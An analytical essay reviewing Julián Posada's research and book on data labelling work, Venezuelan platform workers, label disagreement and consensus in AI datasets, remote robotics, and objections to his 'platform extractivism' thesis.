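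The researchers studied what people needed from documents and did not test whether the new ones improved the labels or the jobs. The wiki at Alamo was meant for workers, but within about a year it had shifted towards serving the client, because the client was paying. This suggests a limit to the proposal, since a better template would not have prevented the shift. Workers would have needed a right to see the document and to have their objections answered.

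Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) report a more promising case in *Reimagining Data Work*. They ran workshops in several languages where journalists and activists labelled news about gender-related violence, and found that the workshops encouraged dialogue and weakened the usual hierarchy of knowledge. However, these participants were already recognised as experts in the subject, whereas commercial data workers seldom get credit for their expertise.

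### When labels should agree

Engineers have a good reason to want fixed instructions. If one worker labels a van as a car and another labels it as a truck, the model is trained on contradictory labels for the same object. CVAT, which makes labelling software, warns in *Consensus in Data Labeling* that when labellers disagree and nobody notices, the model "learns the confusion".

People in the Dispositif study make the same case. Eva, a manager at a Bulgarian BPO, said that problems with labels come less from laziness than from people interpreting the requirements differently. Cecilia, a Tasksource worker, recalled trainers telling her to think like a machine, because if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might fail to recognise one and crash into it. Miceli and Posada present this as training in obedience that shifts the blame for accidents to workers. The trainers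 and the researchers can both be right, since it is unfair to hold a worker who earns about 20 dollars a week responsible for a crash, but the car does need to recognise police cars.

Fixed instructions suit tasks of this kind, where there is a fact to get right or where any sensible convention will do if everyone follows it. For example, it rarely matters whether the outline of a car includes the wing mirrors, as long as all the workers do the same. But requesters still need to hear from workers. One set of road instructions at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying down, and the requester had to add them later. A worker who had seen someone asleep on a bench could have reported the gap sooner if the platform had allowed it. The requester could then have changed the rule for everyone, keeping the labels consistent.

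Content moderation is a harder case. A company can reasonably ask workers to apply its rules uniformly, but their agreement shows only that the rules are clear, not that they are right about what is hateful. A post should therefore be labeled as breaking that company's policy. The problem arises when someone reuses the data as ground truth about hate speech in general. When workers guess a stranger's race from a photograph, consistent instructions only make their guesses consistent.

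The platforms' checks differ in the same way. Showing a worker the same item twice tests whether they are paying attention, so someone who consistently holds an unusual view will pass. Comparing a worker's answer with the client's or the majority's penalises that person along with careless workers. For subjective tasks, a requester could keep the repeated items and drop the comparison.

Machine learning researchers have also begun to question the idea of a single ground truth. In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg and co-authors (2026) write of "ground truths" in the plural, because a project could have constructed different ones from the same material.

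### The consensus trap

In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski gives an example of how a dataset can misrepresent the people who labelled it. Five people tagged the emotions in one short statement. They named seven emotions in total, and only "approval" was chosen twice. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so it recorded the statement as approval, although three of the five had not chosen it.

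*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem. Sheza Munir, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led the review, and Posada is one of its eight authors. The team collected 30,897 records from seven conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. They narrowed these to 3,043 with a keyword search, to 489 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full texts. Three researchers then grouped the papers by theme.

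The "trap" is the habit of treating agreement as proof of quality. If ten people rate a post and only three, all from the group it insults, call it hateful, a majority vote labels it "not hateful". The model is then trained on it as if it had offended nobody. Munir and colleagues found research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, so a vote can discard the ratings of those who understand the insult best. They also cite a study of conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71 percent.

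Researchers have developed several alternatives. A dataset can record how labellers disagreed, so that the model learns, for example, that three in ten people objected. Labellers can also record their reasons or discuss hard cases. In a method called Jury Learning, a developer chooses whose judgements the system should follow. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14 percent of decisions about toxic comments and left the rest unchanged.

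The review also covers a newer practice in which a language model proposes labels and people check them. Checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort. Their agreement may therefore be poor evidence of what they would have answered on their own.

Munir and colleagues connect this to working conditions, as Posada has done since his doctoral research. They report that workers in the Global South hide their own judgements and guess what the requester wants, because otherwise they may not be paid. Several of the studies they cite come from other research groups, so this part of Posada's argument no longer depends on his interviews alone.

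The review can't show how common these practices are in the industry, since companies publish little about how they label commercial data. Its results also depend on which conferences it covers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, supplied more than half of the original records but only 18 of the final 346 papers, partly because its records went through a stricter keyword filter. About 84 percent of the final papers come from conferences on human-computer interaction or on the ethics and social effects of technology, where critics of standard labelling are more likely to publish. The review lists only 21 papers under the theme that gives it its title. It also reports that 72.8 percent of the papers focus on the Global North, but this doesn't show where the labellers live.

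The review also cannot settle when disagreement is informative. Some workers disagree because they know something the others don't, and some because they are tired or misread the question. Munir and colleagues call disagreement a "high-fidelity signal", which is too generous as a general description. Disagreement is more likely to be informative if the same people give the same answer again, if they can explain it, or if others with similar experience agree with them.

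*Reclaiming the Loop* (Munir, 2026) proposes matching tasks to labellers whose identity fits the material and considering their reasons when combining the labels. This would require platforms to collect more personal information from workers they already monitor closely. It would also do little for workers like Posada's interviewees. If they expect to be banned for an unusual answer, they will give the usual one, and no method of combining labels can recover disagreement that was never recorded.

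## The book Platform Extractivism and Posada's public positions

Posada first published his findings on housework, digital wallets and task instructions in separate papers. In *Platform Extractivism*, he brings them together to argue that labour platforms profit from economic crises by drawing value from people who have few other ways to earn, and that this continues a colonial pattern.

"Extractivism" comes from Latin American debates about mining, oil and export farming. Critics use the word for an economy that sells raw materials to richer countries, where most of the profit ends up, and is left with the damage. The Just Tech programme published the book's opening pages as *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026). In a note to them, Posada writes that the idea let him connect data production to "longer histories of labor exploitation, resource appropriation, and colonial power".

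### What the platforms extract

In his 2025 keynote for Data & Society, Posada described generative AI as extracting knowledge and resources from communities, in addition to cheap labour. His earlier papers suggest what he meant. Workers have knowledge of their own languages and societies, but requesters keep only what fits their categories. In Venezuela, the state had paid for laptops and internet access, and relatives did the housework. Platforms paid for none of this but gained a workforce that was ready to start.

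Posada says in University of California Press's *Q&A with Julián Posada* (2026) that the government built this infrastructure almost a decade earlier, when oil revenue was high. Oil therefore helped pay for the equipment that Venezuelans later used to label data for foreign companies, so the comparison with extractivism has a literal basis.

The book also goes beyond the thesis, which focused on coloniality, a lasting hierarchy, by using extractivism to describe how value moves. Platforms use what households and the state have already paid for, and leave them with the risks. Posada calls the way platforms profit from workers' dependence the "extractivist cycle". Extractivism is easier to test than coloniality because one can ask who paid for what and who kept the proceeds.

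Posada's articles on the interviews use pseudonyms for the platforms. The book's first chapter names two of them, Hive and Remotasks, so readers can compare what workers say about these platforms with other evidence.

The publisher's wording of one claim, that today's AI "is not artificial, autonomous, or intelligent", is too strong. A system that learned from human labels can still be intelligent, just as a student who learned from teachers can. The abstract for Posada's conference talk *Data Work and Territory* has almost the same sentence with "not merely" in place of "not", which is much easier to defend.

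### María and Rogelio

The book opens with a Venezuelan couple, María and Rogelio, who had moved to Bogotá with their daughter and son. María, an administrative technician, worked in a nail salon, and Rogelio, a computer science teacher, became a street vendor. Both lost their income because of the pandemic, and they feared that the government would expropriate their home in Venezuela, so they went back.

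A friend told them about Hive and Remotasks. Setting up an account took a lot of effort and the parents looked elsewhere first, but their 13-year-old son opened one on Hive and began labelling cars, signs and buildings on an old Canaima laptop. He eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over two dollars on his first day and moved the money to PayPal to check that it was real. Soon the whole family was working and learning from YouTube tutorials. They divided the tasks so that the children labelled road images, María labelled supermarket products and Rogelio labelled warehouse items.

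The best-paid task they found, called "Beast Mode", was to label objects in apartments filmed by a camera at ground level. In December 2020 the family earned 20 dollars in one day, more than ever before. Early in 2021 their income fell. They could still find tasks, but these paid much less, Beast Mode had disappeared from Hive, and Remotasks had ended its hourly wage programme. When Posada interviewed them that summer, they could no longer make 5 dollars a week on Hive, the minimum for withdrawing money.

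The family said they were grateful for the income and the opportunities, but that the situation had become unsustainable. Their gratitude is good evidence that data work was better than anything else they could find in Venezuela in late 2020, but weak evidence that the terms were fair, since people can be grateful for a bad deal when the alternatives are worse. The case supports Posada's claim about dependence, because four people had organised their days around the work and had no say when the pay fell.

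The family's story is weaker evidence of extraction. Judging whether a platform kept an unfair share requires knowing what its client paid for the labels, and the story gives only the family's side. If the client paid 25 dollars for the labels from that 20-dollar day, the platform extracted hardly anything, but if it paid 200, Posada's word fits. The cut in pay could also have other causes, such as a client finishing a project or more Venezuelans competing for the same tasks. No platform sought the family out, so the scheme that Remotasks ran specifically for Venezuela is better evidence that companies targeted a country in crisis.

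The son's age is the most troubling detail. In the Q&A, Posada says that because families share accounts, nobody, including the platforms and their clients, knows who the data workers are. If he is right, a platform cannot assure a client that no child labelled its data.

Posada also writes that labour like this family's helped make possible generative AI such as DALL-E and ChatGPT. Many data workers did write and rate answers for chatbots, but this family labelled roads, shop products and warehouse goods. Those labels are useful for cars and robots, and nothing in the family's story links them to a chatbot or an image generator.

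### "Ethics from below"

Posada was already writing for a general audience as a doctoral student. In 2021 the technology magazine *Logic* published his article "Family Units", and the AI Now Institute published the essay in which he called for "ethics from below". He means that people with little power over AI, including outsourced workers, should help decide what counts as ethical. The essay's stories about workers are a better argument than its attack on the published principles.

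Several workers told Posada about a task that used pictures of house interiors, apparently taken from the floor. Roberto said naked people often appeared in them, and he doubted that the owners had consented. On the platform's forum, one worker suggested that the residents knew the robot could take pictures but not that humans would look at them. A moderator then told the group not to discuss the project in public.

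These workers had noticed a privacy problem that matters to people outside the industry, and the platform silenced them instead of passing on their concern. Even someone who thinks the pay is fair has a reason to want such workers heard.

A more debatable example is an introductory post for workers on a big technology company's tasks, which explained what to do if a task required something illegal. The answer began, "Drop your morals at the door," and told workers to label such items like any others, or to release the task if they were truly uncomfortable. Part of this advice is sensible, since a company can't build a filter for pornography without labelled examples, but the post offered no way to report anything.

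Posada also describes Juan, who liked working at home near his family. Juan earned less than 10 dollars a week at first, then worked his way up to 40, and once made 70. Then the platform banned him without a reason and kept two weeks of his wages, or about 80 dollars at his usual rate.

As remedies, Posada proposes recognising the work, guaranteeing workers' rights and including their views in the design of the systems. He doesn't say who would enforce these measures. A year earlier he had criticised ethical frameworks because nobody enforces them, and the same objection applies to his own proposals. Some of the failures he describes would be easy to fix, though. A platform could give reasons for a ban, pay out what a worker has already earned, and give workers a way to report tasks like the one with the house interiors.

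### The keynote and the interviews

By May 2025 Posada had widened his argument from labelling to generative AI. He spoke at the opening of a Data & Society workshop on what generative AI means for workers, and told three stories about the conditions that make it possible. Afterwards he and Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society discussed how AI flattens creative expression and how to protect data workers. They also discussed who should count as a data worker, and Posada said that "we all do data work when we interact with AI."

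This is true in the sense that companies can learn from how people use a chatbot. But someone who corrects a chatbot's answer can stop without losing anything, which María and Rogelio could not do. If everyone is a data worker, the term no longer distinguishes the people Posada most wants to protect. The argument about creative work is more promising. The references for the talk include an article on the trend of making ChatGPT pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Artists whose style a model imitates may not have agreed to this or received anything for it, so "extraction" arguably describes their position better than that of workers who were paid, however badly.

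Posada discussed Venezuela again in *"Platform Extractivism"* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview broadcast in August, two months before the book came out. He said that whole communities had depended on data work during the pandemic, for as little as 50 cents an hour. This is consistent with the AI Now essay, in which Melba, the retired oil worker, earns 15 to 20 dollars a week working full time, or 38 to 50 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. Juan's usual 40 dollars would come to a dollar an hour, so 50 cents is closer to the bottom of that range than the middle.

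He also said that "the algorithm here is the manager". Software assigns the tasks and checks the answers, but his own interviews show that people manage workers too. When a face recognition check failed to confirm Roberto's identity and he asked for help, a human moderator expelled him from the platform's Discord server. (The paper on wages places the identity check at Airtm, the wallet company.) A remedy that changed only the software would not have helped Roberto.

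Workers rarely learn what their labels are for. Posada says in the Q&A that some platforms' clients include carmakers, robotics companies and even military institutions. A worker who objects to military uses therefore cannot avoid them. Casilli, who appeared on the same programme, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, said companies are secretive partly to hide new models from competitors and partly because they worry that workers who talk to each other will coordinate their answers. He thinks they also want to hide the workers and keep them from organising.

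In the Tech Policy Press interview in November, Posada repeated his complaint that AI ethics principles hardly mention labour. Hendrix introduced him with a broader claim from the book, that AI has yet to bring most people freedom either to work or from work, and that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. The point about doctors and lawyers could mean that they train AI as a sideline, or that medicine and law are themselves turning into gig work, which would be a much bigger change.

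There is good evidence that insecure AI training work has reached professionals. In *Humans in the machine* (2026), the Turkish news site Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) follows Katya, a writer who had lost content marketing work to AI. Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, hired her to write sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. She had to install monitoring software, and managers called the customer only "the client". The project stopped after two days, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first meeting.

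Katya's conditions resemble the Venezuelans' in almost everything except pay. The advertisement that first led her to Mercor offered $45 an hour or more. But she was an unemployed writer who needed the income, and her case doesn't show that hospitals or law firms are adopting the same terms.

### Robots with distant operators

Posada extended the argument to physical labour with his former supervisor and James Steinhoff. In *Remote robotics, or the digital re-embodiment of labour*, Steinhoff, Posada and Delfanti (2025) study logistics robots that people control from a distance. They call this "re-embodiment", meaning that a human still has to control the machine's body, but from somewhere else.

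Companies have long been able to send office work abroad, but people who moved boxes had to be in the warehouse. With a remotely operated robot, a company could in principle hire the operator wherever wages are lowest. Steinhoff and colleagues conclude that the technology continues existing patterns of exploitation and extends capital's reach. They also argue that it constrains the communities and territories where remote workers live. Posada makes a similar point about Venezuela, where workers had to rely on their homes and neighbourhoods for what a workplace would normally provide.

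Others see benefits in the same machines. Logic's *The Body Shop* reports that promoters of remote robotics in Japan want to open service jobs to disabled people, elderly people and people caring for children at home. Foreigners kept out by immigration law could also do these jobs. For a disabled person in Tokyo, the robot could be the only way to get a job. A foreign operator would also gain a job, but the country using their labour could still refuse them entry. Whether this is exploitation depends on the pay and rights that come with the job, which the technology does not determine.

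Robot operators may also have more bargaining power than data workers, because a robot stops when its operator logs off, while a labeller's task can be done by someone else an hour later. A strike, which Posada's interviewees discussed but never held, might be more effective in a warehouse of remotely operated robots.

### Reception and objections

Most of the praise for *Platform Extractivism* so far is on its publisher's page, because academic journals usually take a year or more to review a book. Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writes there that the book "demonstrates conclusively" that AI systems perpetuate colonialism and resource extraction. Mark Graham calls it "grounded and uncompromising". Paola Ricaurte Quijano says it exposes how the industry profits from the Global South's cheap labour, public infrastructure and knowledge. Publishers print endorsements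 to sell books, and 38 interviews can't support D'Ignazio's "conclusively". Hendrix also mentions that an earlier guest, Alondra Nelson, had recommended the book to his listeners.

An economist might object that the platforms paid better than the alternatives. Casilli told Democracy Now! that even a few dollars were appealing in Venezuela. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, Anwar and Graham note that online work brings jobs to parts of Africa with low incomes and high unemployment, though they focus as much on the precarity of those jobs as on the freedom. Posada accepts much of this. He wrote in the AI Now essay that platforms offer low barriers to entry and a steady income in dollars, and he reports that María and Rogelio were grateful.

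Posada answers that the income doesn't last and that workers bear the risk. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* gives another example, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who joined the platform Appen as a student to earn extra money while she prepared for a career in oil. When Venezuela's economy collapsed, the side job became her full-time work. The objection refutes the claim that data work made Venezuelans worse off, but Posada's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He needs to show that the platforms could have offered better terms but didn't have to because people were desperate. That is plausible, but showing it would require evidence from the platforms' prices and profits.

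The objection also matters for policy, because a rule that makes Venezuelan labour much more expensive could lead platforms to leave, and then people like María and Rogelio would lose the income.

Other critics may think that the comparison with mining goes too far. Venezuela loses the oil it exports, but Rogelio can still recognise a warehouse shelf after labelling one, and labelling does not poison rivers. Posada's reply is in the chapter title "No Data Without Territory". The work needs electricity, water and people to look after the worker, all in a particular place. That is correct, but a freelance translator in Caracas needs the same things, and few people would call translation extractive.

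The references for his keynote suggest a better reply. They include Karl Polanyi's idea of "fictitious commodities", things such as land and labour that markets treat as goods although nobody produced them for sale. A mining company can exhaust land without paying to restore it. Similarly, a platform can use up a person's time and health while relatives restore them without pay. On this reading, extractivism means taking something without paying for its renewal. Posada's evidence about households supports this meaning much better than it supports a comparison with oil. But this meaning would also apply to many other badly paid jobs, so Posada would still have to explain what is special about platforms.

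The age of the fieldwork is a more practical problem, because Posada interviewed the workers before ChatGPT existed. A commentary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that data work has since become hard to find in Venezuela. Generative AI has become better at producing its own training data, so companies are cutting simple tasks and asking for more specialised evaluation. Posada points out in the Q&A that AI is more than chatbots, and simple labelling survives. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, found that most of the workers interviewed still did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones and self-driving cars. They normally earned 6 Australian dollars a day or less, while specialists with doctorates in richer countries could earn 400 to 800 an hour.

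The low end of this market is still much as Posada described it, though less of it is in Venezuela. The speed with which companies moved on also supports his argument about dependence. Highly paid experts are harder to fit into the theory. Katya accepted the Sunday evening job because the previous one had vanished, and María and Rogelio would recognise that insecurity. But if work at 45 dollars an hour counts as extraction because it is insecure, the term covers much of the ordinary labour market and no longer explains why so many of the workers were Venezuelan.
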